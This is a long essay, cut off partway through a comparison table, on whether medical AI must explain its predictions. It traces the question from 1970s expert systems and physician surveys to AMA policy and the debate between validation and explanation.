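# Must medical AI explain its predictions? Doctors' demand for reasons and the burden of proof on new diagnostic tools

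## Where the demand for reasons comes from

Medical artificial intelligence is software that takes in a patient's data, such as a scan, blood results or a written record, and returns a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a recommended treatment. When a health professional receives this output and makes the decision, the software counts as clinical decision support. Many recent systems use machine learning, in which developers run a program that extracts patterns from many past cases instead of writing out medical rules themselves. These systems often give an answer without reasons. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since at least the mid-2010s about whether doctors and patients should accept such answers, and an older version of the dispute goes back to the 1970s.

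Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, put the case for demanding reasons into a single paragraph. They begin with an obstacle to wider use, namely that patients and doctors do not understand how the predictions come about. A program may tell malignant from benign tumours reliably and still offer no explanation. From there the argument takes four steps:

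1. Clinicians cannot always account for their own inferences, which may rest on experience and intuition more than on explicit criteria, and they do not make the best use of all the evidence.
2. Many people nevertheless think that, since the technology is new, "the burden of proof is on machine learning to account for its predictions".
3. If doctors do not understand why the algorithm made a diagnosis, it is unclear why patients should trust the treatment that follows from it.
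4. Without some grasp of how the model reached its conclusion, informed consent may be impossible.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument without it. Watson and colleagues place this burden on machine learning because it is new, and they hold that a new method must be explained even where an established practice need not be. They need this claim because they admit that clinicians are opaque too. Without it, the admission would count against their whole argument, since medicine has always accepted doctors who cannot fully say how they knew something, and could accept software of the same kind.

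This step also has the least support. Watson and colleagues support their claim about the obstacle with an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, their claim about clinicians' intuition with a magazine article, and their claim about how clinicians handle evidence with a paper on how doctors and patients understand health statistics. They cite nothing for the sentence about the burden of proof. Lipton's essay itself offers little evidence of what doctors think. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) opens with a fictional machine learning researcher who protests that no doctor will accept an unexplained prediction from a neural network. Lipton complains that this line is often repeated at conferences, though few of the people who repeat it have asked doctors what they want.

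Lipton has a different answer to the objection that people are opaque too. People explain their actions by drawing on a broad knowledge of how society and the physical world work. Few, if any, deny this and have therefore stopped asking others for their reasons. Such explanations may be incomplete or even false, but dismissing them altogether "tramples on common sense". On this view, the difference between a doctor and a network does not depend on the network being new, so it would remain after the network became familiar. Watson and colleagues base the burden of proof on novelty, which means it must lapse at some point, but they do not say when.

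The steps about trust and consent are posed as questions, and neither depends on the technology being new. If a patient has no ground to trust a diagnosis that the doctor does not understand, that is as true of a tool used for thirty years as of a new one, and arguably of a senior colleague's hunch as well. The phrase about accounting for predictions is ambiguous, since a developer could account for them by showing how the model arrives at them or by showing that they usually turn out right. Watson and colleagues mean showing how the model works. They call it essential, on moral, legal and scientific grounds, that doctors and patients can understand and explain the predictions. They think it would be a mistake to confine medicine to simpler algorithms, and ask instead for better methods of explanation. They also cite a pneumonia model that wrongly rated asthmatic patients as low risk, and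 a European data protection law that some scholars read as granting a right to explanation.

### How a verdict arises without a reason

Watson and colleagues worry most about deep neural networks, the usual technique for reading medical images. Xconomy's *EOW Reading List* describes one from Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford University, trained on thousands of skin images that dermatologists had already classified. The network outperformed dermatologists at identifying skin cancer.

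In rough outline, training begins when an image enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. These numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), applies a simple mathematical function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a figure between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as the probability of cancer. The weights are random at first, so the figure is worthless. A training program compares it with the dermatologist's label, calculates which small change to each weight would have brought the figure closer to that label, makes the changes and moves on to more images. After many rounds, the network separates the labelled cases well and, if the training has succeeded, new cases too.

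Nobody states what makes a mole suspicious at any point in this process. The labels record the dermatologists' diagnoses but not their reasons, and training produces a long list of numbers. Watson and colleagues note that deep networks routinely have millions of these numbers, spread over thousands of nodes. No single number stands for an irregular border or a change of colour. A hospital could print out every weight and check every multiplication, and its dermatologists would still learn nothing more about their patient. Here, a black box model means one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they have access to its code and numbers.

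Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, draw on the computer scientist Anders Søgaard to distinguish two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced the model's particular weights; small changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can produce a different model. Inference opacity, the kind a doctor encounters when treating a patient, means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, because the model has more parts than a person can hold in mind.

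Developers have two main ways to deal with a black box. They can instead build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see how each factor moves its output. An example is a score that adds a fixed number of points for age and for each abnormal test. Or they can keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards to approximate what the model did. For images, a common kind is the saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the result. An explanation is any account of how or why a system reached a particular output. It is faithful if it matches what drove that output, and a post hoc explanation can read well without being faithful.

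People can also judge a black box by its error rates. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a suspicious mole, and 100 of them have cancer. A program flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is 90%. It clears 810 of the 900 patients without cancer, so its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is also 90%. It has missed ten cancers and raised 90 false alarms, so half of the 180 patients it flagged don't have cancer. Which error is worse depends on the disease. Anna Goldenberg, who was building a model to predict cardiac arrests, said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that missed cases are the big problem there, although doctors may stop paying attention to a system that raises too many false alarms.

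Figures like these come from validation, which means testing a tool on new patients to measure its accuracy and, at best, its effect on their health. They can be calculated without looking inside the program, but they describe the thousand patients as a group. A doctor with one flagged patient knows that the flag is right about half the time, but the program does not show whether it is right for this patient. A good reason might help the doctor judge that. Giving a reason might also make a wrong flag more convincing and so increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

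### Tracing the steps and justifying them

The demand for reasons is much older than these networks. In the 1970s, most medical programs were expert systems, collections of rules that specialists dictated and programmers typed in. Anyone who could read the code could see how they worked, but their builders still thought doctors would want an explanation.

The history of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on treating infections, shows how the demand for reasons took hold. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, explanation began as a debugging command that displayed the rule the program was applying, in the programming language LISP. The team saw that the same rule in English would give a doctor some idea of why the program was asking a question. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose own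 kidney program made good decisions but left him dissatisfied, wrote that a program for experts "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms that a physician can understand. The Stanford group found this immediately intuitive. They added a WHY command, which let the user climb the chain of reasoning towards the program's overall goal, and a HOW command, which led down its branches. By 1977 *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, opened by stating as fact that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The retrospective chapter adds a reason that has outlasted the software, which is that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do and so must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate.

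William Swartout, then a researcher at MIT, noticed that commands of this kind answered only some of doctors' questions. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes his work with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The toxic dose of digitalis is close to the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask their questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which the program could answer. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program had applied the right rule but contained no statement of the rule's purpose, so Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

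The program's built-in explanations were accurate, since the text came straight from its own steps, but most of that text was bookkeeping. When a user typed "why?" at a request for the patient's calcium level, the program printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Its report on a patient with an underactive thyroid listed the conditions it had added to and removed from various internal lists, and showed that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but did not plainly state that the program was going to lower the dose.

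Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguished a description of what a program did from a justification, which shows why its actions are "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain", in this case medicine. The program doesn't have to contain the knowledge behind a justification, because it can run without that knowledge, just as a cook can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

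In response, Swartout built XPLAIN, a program that wrote another program and recorded its reasoning. Swartout gave it medical facts, for instance that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can end in a dangerous rhythm. Swartout also gave it general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a finding that adds to the drug's dangerous effect. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals until it reached operations that a computer can carry out. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the facts for findings that lead to the same danger as the drug, identified low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dose reduction for each. It stored every such match. When a doctor later typed "why?" at the request for a potassium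 value, the finished adviser could use the stored match to explain in English that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

Reasons are harder to get from a trained network than from either version of the digitalis adviser. The older version lacked its reasons only because the programmers, who knew them, had left them out of the code, whereas nobody ever knew the skin cancer network's reasons. A complete and faithful trace of the network's arithmetic is available, but it consists of millions of multiplications with no principle of dermatology attached to any of them. When Watson and colleagues object to verdicts "without any accompanying justification", they are asking, in Swartout's terms, for more than an account of the computation. Some critics of current explanation methods, whose arguments Hatherley and colleagues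 review, similarly argue that a method may show how a model arrived at an output without showing that the doctor ought to accept it.

### Asking the doctors

Swartout thought most physicians would reject a program that only collects data and delivers an answer. He argued by analogy with human consultants, whom doctors question and expect to defend their advice. The best early evidence about doctors themselves comes from a Stanford questionnaire answered by 146 physicians and reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981). Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford clinical faculty and affiliated doctors in the surrounding community, of whom 41% replied.

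One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a computer consultant should do or be. Respondents marked their agreement in five grades, which the researchers converted to a scale from -2 to +2. A positive average meant that the doctors judged a capability important. Explaining its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians ranked first, at 1.42, and the doctors agreed more closely on it than on any other item. Portability and ease of access came second, at 1.14. The demands that the system never make an error in treatment planning and never make an incorrect diagnosis were near the bottom, at -0.25 and -0.45. Only the suggestion that it should become the standard for acceptable medical practice scored lower, at -0.80.

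The result is good evidence that doctors around Stanford wanted explanations, and that this was true across different types of doctor. Surgeons were less enthusiastic about medical computing than other specialists, and private practitioners expected less benefit from it than academics did, but these groups did not differ in what they demanded of it. People who knew something about computers wanted explanations too. Among the half of the course participants who filled in the questionnaire a second time, demands rose after the teaching and their order stayed the same.

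It is less clear how widely the finding applies. More than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and nearly all the rest had ties to the same medical school. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, though on the next page they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. The questionnaire also measured opinions about systems that most respondents had never used, and 46% reported no experience with computers. It could not show whether doctors who asked for explanations would turn down a useful program that lacked them.

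Doctors gave a low score to the requirement that a consultant never make a diagnostic error. A doctor could care a great deal about accuracy and still reject that requirement, since no human consultant meets it, and no item on the list was about matching a specialist's accuracy. The gap between 1.42 and -0.45 therefore does not show that doctors would rather have an explained answer than a correct one. Teach and Shortliffe go beyond their figures when they call it clear that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is.

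Later surveys have come closer to making respondents choose, and their results seem to depend a good deal on how the question is asked. When researchers ask about reasons alone, support is very high. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey from Romania, found that 87.8% of respondents would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, from the same year, 79% of the acute care staff who responded agreed that understanding how a system generates its outputs increases trust. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead had 2,708 Chinese physicians rank five properties of a prescribing system against one another. Expediency, which chiefly meant fitting into the working day and saving time, had an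 average rank of 1.9, followed by vetted efficacy at 2.0. Explainability was well behind at 3.5. The surveys also differ in country and medical task, so the format of the question cannot fully explain the contrast. But interviews also suggest that explanations are a lower priority. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), 23 British clinicians discussed software that reads heart tracings. Most had no particular wish to know how an algorithm decides, provided that its accuracy was high, and several described clinical judgment itself as a black box.

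The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken up the demand all the same. In June 2025 it adopted a policy that calls for clinical tools to be explainable and for an independent third party, rather than the developer, to decide whether a tool qualifies as explainable. Under the policy, explainability must not replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials, a condition that Teach and Shortliffe's respondents had no chance to add.

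Doctors seem to want reasons most when a system's recommendation conflicts with their own opinion. In the Chinese survey by Zhang and colleagues, explainability ranked low overall, but 47% of the physicians stressed that a system must explain itself in such cases. Similarly, one person trying out the digitalis adviser in 1979 asked how the program had calculated a figure because it was "a little lower than I anticipated".

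## The case that doctors and patients are owed reasons

Doctors may want reasons from a diagnostic tool without being entitled to them. To defend the demand, one has to connect it to something that doctors already owe their patients. Writers on medical AI offer four such connections and often run them together. Separated and put as strongly as possible, they make up the following argument:

1. A doctor who acts on a recommendation is responsible for the decision and must be able to defend it.
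2. A tool that is accurate on average will still be wrong for some patients, and the doctor must be able to notice when its advice does not fit the patient in the room.
3. Patients cannot check the tool themselves. They trust the doctor, so the doctor's own trust in the tool must have good grounds.
4. Patients have a right to take part in choosing their treatment, and they can do so only if the doctor can tell them why one option looks better than another.
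5. To meet these requirements, a doctor must know the tool's reasons for its output, and a black box model does not supply them.
6. Therefore doctors should not, as a rule, base their decisions on the recommendations of black box models.

The first four premises describe duties that the medical profession recognised long before computers, and few critics reject them outright. The fifth is more open to dispute because it turns a duty to have reasons into a duty to have the tool's reasons.

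### The doctor's responsibility for the decision

The American Medical Association demands explanations mainly to protect physician autonomy. Its Council on Science and Public Health made the case in Report 8-A-25, which appears in *Reference Committee E* (2025), a collection of papers for the AMA's annual meeting. The council calls a tool explainable if an expert in the field could understand its decisions and evaluate their accuracy. In its view, an explainable algorithm adds to the doctor's skills, because the doctor can use its output or discard it when training and experience suggest otherwise. Without an explanation, the council argues, the doctor's expertise no longer plays a part in the decision. The doctor receives information that they "may feel compelled to act upon" without knowing where it came from or how good it is.

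The council illustrates this with an imaginary program that advises on antibiotics. The black box version returns only "treat" or "do not treat". A doctor may feel pressed to defer to a specialised tool, and can say little when the patient asks why they won't get a prescription. The explainable version compares the patient with 5,000 others of similar age, sex, weight, social history and temperature. It reports an 80% likelihood of a mild viral infection and a 5% chance of a severe bacterial one, and advises against antibiotics because of side effects and antibiotic resistance. The council admits that this explanation may contain mistakes or miss something important. But a doctor who reads it might realise that a culture would better distinguish the two kinds of infection, and so give the advice less weight. The doctor would still learn that similar patients are at low risk.

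The second version is clearly more useful, mostly because it includes two probabilities, a description of the comparison group and a statement of the harms to be weighed. A developer with good enough test data could add all of these to the output of a black-box model. The second version gives medical grounds for the program's advice but reveals almost nothing about how the program arrived at the figure of 80%.

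Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One legal argument they collected is that doctors who use a black box cannot defend their decisions in court. If the patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed the output cannot show that it was reasonable, and a doctor who rejected it cannot show what was wrong with it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that good decisions sometimes turn out badly, and that doctors should be judged on whether their way of deciding met the standard of care. In their view, a doctor should weigh the output alongside everything else known about the patient.

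They compare this with clinical practice guidelines, which doctors consult but are not bound by. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since a guideline usually comes with a written rationale that a doctor can read and dispute. But it does show that doctors can responsibly use advice that they know is not fully supported by evidence.

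Under existing AMA policy, doctors should not be liable for an AI tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. Tyroch (2026) reprints this policy in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution for the association's private practice section. By the policy's standard, a doctor is responsible for the choice to rely on the tool, and most of the evidence that could defend that choice is about how well the tool performs.

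### Noticing that the advice does not fit

A doctor cannot tell from a system's good overall record which patients are the exceptions. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general, for example by ranking its most important inputs, from explaining which inputs mattered for one patient. The explanation for one patient may show an unusual pattern that points to a false prediction. Amann and colleagues concede that established tests do not offer this. Laboratory staff know which chemical reactions a test depends on but cannot explain an individual result. Requiring case-by-case explanations therefore holds AI to a higher standard than a blood test, though Amann and colleagues think that some uses will regularly need them to protect patients.

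The usual illustration comes from outside medicine. The AMA council describes a program that researchers used to distinguish wolves from huskies, to help track endangered species. It became very good at detecting wolves, but it had actually learned to detect snow, which happened to be in every picture of a wolf. The council argues that any expert would have discarded the program's results if it had been required to explain them. Amann and colleagues describe a medical counterpart at Mount Sinai hospital, where a model that read X-rays was very good at identifying high-risk patients. Its performance collapsed elsewhere because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used only for high-risk patients in intensive care.

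These faults affected the whole model, and ordinary testing can expose such faults. Pictures of wolves on grass would have revealed the first, and the trial of the X-ray model outside Mount Sinai revealed that something was wrong with it. The AMA council's other example is a black box model, sold by the health records company Epic, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers measured its performance without any account of its reasoning, and found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, when only 7% had sepsis.

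The premise is stronger when the tool is sound but the patient is unusual. Suppose the antibiotic program rates a patient as low risk mainly because of a normal temperature, but the doctor knows the patient has just taken paracetamol, which lowers fever. If the program shows how much the temperature counted, the doctor can discount the rating. Otherwise the doctor may suspect a problem but can't tell whether the temperature decided the result.

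Blackman and Veerapen suggest that doctors compare a patient's demographic details with those of the people in the training data. This would protect patients from groups the data hardly covered, but not the patient who took paracetamol, who may be typical in every recorded respect. Blackman and Veerapen also cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell a system's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones. An explanation could help this patient only if it were faithful and the doctor used it well. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

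### The chain of trust

Patients seem to accept that judging the tool is the doctor's job. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study of patients at increased risk, found that they regarded AI predictions as more objective than doctors' predictions. They still thought it essential for the doctor to assess whether the application was reliable and effective, and did not think patients could or should do this themselves.

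Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe the result as a chain of trust. Doctors decide whether to trust the model's output, and patients decide whether to trust the doctors' reliance on it. They argue that this trust needs a justification, and that a model that cannot give intelligible reasons undermines the doctor's justification. Not every explanation would restore that trust, in their view, because one that is plausible but unfaithful to how the model reached its output may produce misplaced confidence.

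*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* gives a more detailed list of conditions that must hold for patients to be justified in trusting a doctor to decide with them. The doctor must understand why the patient's condition may call for treatment, trust the source of the evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and convey all this clearly. Trusting the source includes trusting its reasoning. A doctor could presumably do that by following the reasoning or by having seen it tested, so the list does not settle whether patients can justifiably trust a doctor who relies on a black box.

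Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that relying on a black box changes the relationship between doctor and patient. A patient can trust doctors as experts when they recommend a treatment on their own judgment. But if doctors defer to a black box, they can't explain its recommendation any better than the patient can, even though both may have excellent evidence that the system is accurate. The patient may then come to see the system as the expert and must trust it directly.

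This treats doctors and patients as too alike. A doctor can read the validation study, judge whether it covered patients like their own, and notice if the tool does badly on the ward. Few patients can do any of this, so they still depend on the doctor's competence and honesty.

The AMA council cites a study in which 81% of participants ignored an automated tool's advice even after being told that the tool was doing better than they were. Other studies suggest that people may disregard a black box after a single failure, but may keep using a tool, with more caution, if they can see the flaw in its reasoning. These findings are a practical reason to provide explanations. They do not show that trust without explanations is unjustified, and the participants who ignored the better tool were probably making a mistake.

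### Choosing a treatment together

In shared decision-making, a doctor must do more than give a correct recommendation. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, the clinician helps the patient understand the illness, asks what matters most to them, and sets out the options with their risks and benefits. The two then work out which option best fits the patient's values. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* gives the example of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts of the breast, for which doctors may offer surgery or active surveillance. The article argues that if an AI tool helps with the choice, the patient and practitioner need to know how and why it made its recommendation.

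Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, derives a duty to explain from the AMA's code of medical ethics, and notes that other major codes contain the same principles. The code requires doctors to provide effective care and to respect patients' dignity and autonomy. Chan argues that doctors cannot meet these requirements unless they can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. If a black box selects the diagnosis or treatment, neither the doctor nor the system can explain it. Chan therefore concludes that doctors should avoid what the paper calls straightforward uses of black boxes, even reliable ones.

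Chan defends the claim separately for diagnosis and treatment. Some patients deny an upsetting diagnosis because they lack information, and a doctor who can explain it may dispel their doubt before it interferes with treatment. Understanding how the doctor reached the diagnosis also gives the patient some dignity. As for treatment, a doctor who doesn't know why the system recommended one plan can't properly advise on the alternatives, and will find it harder to persuade the patient to continue despite side effects. Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment when their doctor answers all their questions. But patients ask about many things, such as pain, cost and recovery time, and a doctor who uses a black box can still answer most of these questions.

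Chan permits black boxes in two situations. A doctor may use one as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker, if the doctor can independently confirm its suggestion after seeing it. Desperately ill patients may also consent to its use, as they might to an experimental therapy, because they have little to lose. The co-pilot rule would allow much decision support, but it would exclude black boxes where they might add most, in detecting things that no doctor could confirm. Chan accepts this limit as necessary for good care, though a patient whose disease only the black box would have caught might not agree that the care was good.

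Bjerring and Busch assume that black-box systems will come to outperform doctors. They argue that doctors will then have a duty, other things being equal, to follow these systems, just as a general practitioner who is unsure about a scan should defer to an expert. But in patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient are meant to share information and deliberate together. To show the conflict, Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that uses millions of patient records and hundreds of variables to predict an aggressive breast cancer. It gives a patient, Mary, a 92% risk. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can tell her only that the network is very accurate.

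In a second version, the network ranks removal of both breasts first, well ahead of chemotherapy and the hormonal treatment that Mary would strongly prefer. The doctor can discuss the side effects of each treatment but can't say why the hormonal treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed choice. They leave open whether medicine should restrict black boxes or relax its ideals, whereas Chan says doctors should avoid black boxes.

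Doctors often have no answer to Mary's question about her risk anyway. Blackman and Veerapen point to idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and to diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. They found no writer who held that such diagnoses prevent informed consent to treatment, and suspect a double standard.

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody understands. Chan, like Bjerring and Busch, argues that black boxes are different because the doctor at least knows who took part in such a drug's trials and how they fared. But a developer could publish the same facts about a black box. Chan replies that the doctor still would not know which of the patient's characteristics the model had weighed heavily, whereas a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which ones led to the prescription. This is a real difference,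 and it matters most when the model has given weight to something misleading, as with the patient who took paracetamol.

Treatment rankings raise a further difficulty because they depend on values. Chan credits the ethicist McDougall with pointing out that a system that ranks treatments must assume some priority, such as longer life over less suffering. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a decision is justifiable to patients only if it is compatible with their values and they can see that it is. In their view, making the algorithm transparent does not achieve this. Mary could study every weight in the network and still not know whether the treatment it ranked first suited the life she wanted.

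### What the AMA adopted

The AMA council did not conclude that medicine should refuse whatever it cannot explain. It notes that researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, and asks why people consider explanations more important for AI than for medicine's other black boxes, a question it leaves open as beyond the scope of its report. It also warns that strictly requiring explanations would shut out tools that detect patterns unknown to medicine. In one study, a program identified type 2 diabetes from recordings of 11 spoken words, with over 70% accuracy. The researchers suggested that blood sugar might affect the elasticity of the vocal cords, but nobody has established the link. For such a cheap screening tool, the council thinks that clear information about risks and benefits, which a randomised trial could provide, might build more trust than an explanation would.

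The policy that delegates adopted in June 2025 accordingly strongly prefers explainable tools but does not ban others. As Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, explainable tools with safety and efficacy data should be the norm. Exceptions should be "rare and justified", and they also need safety and efficacy data before doctors adopt them or regulators approve them. Independent third parties, which could be regulators or specialty societies, judge whether a tool is explainable, but an explanation that satisfies them does not replace trials. A developer's interest in protecting intellectual property does not outweigh the need for an explanation.

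To count as explainable, a tool must give an explanation that a "qualified human" can interpret and act on. The council had proposed the term "trained expert". Elsewhere in AMA policy, as Tyroch reprints it, a qualified human is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The AMA press release uses the looser phrase "physicians, and other qualified humans". Either way, the explanation has to satisfy a professional, and patients depend on that professional to pass it on.

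The AMA's policy requires a tool to have both an explanation and good safety and efficacy data, but it can waive the explanation in rare cases. It does not waive the data requirement, even for a tool that explains its predictions.

In June 2026 the delegates added a policy on clinical decision support. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the policy commits the AMA to promoting explainability so that physicians have enough information to make sound decisions. Depending on the tool, that information may include its data sources and a grading of the medical evidence. The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and validating that evidence. Graded evidence can show a doctor that a recommendation is medically reasonable without showing how the model produced it, so the policy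 leans towards justification in Swartout's sense.

The association demands more of health insurers. When an insurer uses an algorithm to refuse coverage, the association wants it to disclose the specific clinical logic, the sources and the version history to the physician and the patient.

### Reasons for relying on a tool

A doctor can have good reasons for relying on a tool without knowing why it produced a particular output. Mary's doctor could tell her how often the network's high-risk predictions had come true, that the network had done better than specialists in tests on women like her, and what she could do next. Bjerring and Busch consider a similar answer, in which the doctor cites the system's reliability and admits to not understanding how it works, but they doubt that it would be "even minimally informative for normal people". That seems too harsh, because Mary would learn how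 worried she should be and why she should believe the prediction, which is a large part of what she needs to act.

A doctor who can honestly cite sound tests of the tool on similar patients, and who has considered the rest of the case, can defend the decision without an explanation of the tool's prediction. The same tests give the doctor grounds to trust the tool and the patient grounds to trust the doctor. The arguments from responsibility and from the chain of trust therefore no longer require an explanation. Where no sound tests exist, both arguments apply again, but an explanation would be a poor substitute for the missing tests.

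The argument from fit still holds, because the doctor has the same reasons to rely on the antibiotic program for every patient in the group its developers tested. Those reasons cannot show that the patient who took paracetamol is an exception. Sometimes the doctor can find this out by other means, such as a culture, and Chan's co-pilot rule covers those cases. When no independent check is available, the tool's reasons for this particular output may be the only warning that the patient is an exception.

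The argument from shared decision-making still holds in part. To choose between surgery, chemotherapy and hormones, Mary needs to know the likely benefits and harms of each, and a well-tested black box could supply those figures. She also needs to know the goal used to rank the treatments, which the developers chose and can state without explaining how the model works. But they may be unable to say why the hormonal treatment scored so low, and the reason could matter. Perhaps many women in the data stopped taking the hormones early. If Mary is sure that she would continue, the figure may underestimate her chances, and without the reason neither she nor her doctor could tell.

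## The case that a new tool owes proof that it works, not reasons

Mary's doctor could justify relying on the network by citing tests of it. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that in much of medicine no better justification exists, and that a general requirement for AI systems to provide explanations for their outputs is unfounded and could harm patients. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View, on which clinicians are justified in using a black box's output once the system has met the same safety and reliability standards as drugs and devices. Holm defends the rival Explanation View, on which clinicians also need to understand why the system produced that output.

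### Bridges and medicines

London starts with structural engineering, where the demand for reasons makes sense. An engineer designing a bridge knows which properties of the site and materials matter, and can calculate how the bridge will behave under load to within a small margin of error. The engineer can therefore explain each decision, and other people can use the explanation to see which features are negotiable and to hold the engineer accountable for avoidable mistakes. London traces this ideal of expertise to Aristotle, who contrasted it with mere experience. An experienced person may know that chicken keeps people healthy, while an expert also knows that it does so because it is a lean meat.

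Engineers can meet this standard because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors usually don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and by the time London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Researchers choose new drugs partly based on theories about disease, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use. Everyday clinical judgment is often just as opaque. Patients on a ward differ from the participants in trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex and other illnesses using associations they may be unable to state, and equally qualified colleagues might adjust differently.

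London then argues that plausible explanations have sometimes made medicine worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A false theory about how drugs act also led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these participants developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

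The doctors in these cases could have given their patients a plausible reason for the treatment, and only testing showed that the reason was wrong. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories that supposedly explain them, which makes tested accuracy the better ground for trust.

This history makes a strong case for testing but a weaker one against explanations. The surgeons' mistake was to rely on a theory instead of a trial, and someone who demands both a trial and an explanation, as the AMA normally does, would not repeat it. The theories were also about why a treatment works in general, whereas an explanation of a tool's output can be limited to which facts about this patient affected the prediction. That would be enough for a doctor to spot the patient who took paracetamol.

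London also worries that explanations of this modest kind will lead people to mistake a model's associations for causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of hospital readmission. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient out of hospital. The pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as low risk, which London similarly reads as a warning against using a model for a question its data cannot answer.

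### What developers would have to prove

Under London's demanding alternative, regulators would limit each tool to the tasks for which its developers had shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would first make sure that their data suited the decision. They would then test the tool on several sets of data from different settings and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate.

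Researchers would next run prospective trials, following patients forward in time to compare the tool with standard care on clinically important outcomes. If doctors already perform the same task, researchers would measure their accuracy too. Hospitals would continue to audit the tool after adopting it, because changes in clinical practice can make it less accurate.

London thinks these rules would provide much of what people want from explanations. Doctors and patients would know what a tool is for, how well it performs and what limits apply to its use, and they could hold someone accountable for exceeding them.

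### Five more missed patients

An invented example shows what London thinks is at stake. A screening programme tests 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease that is deadly unless treated early. The programme can use a black box with 90% sensitivity or a simple point score with 85% sensitivity. Both have 90% specificity.

| | Black box | Point score |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 85 |
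| Ill people missed | 10 | 15 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 990 |

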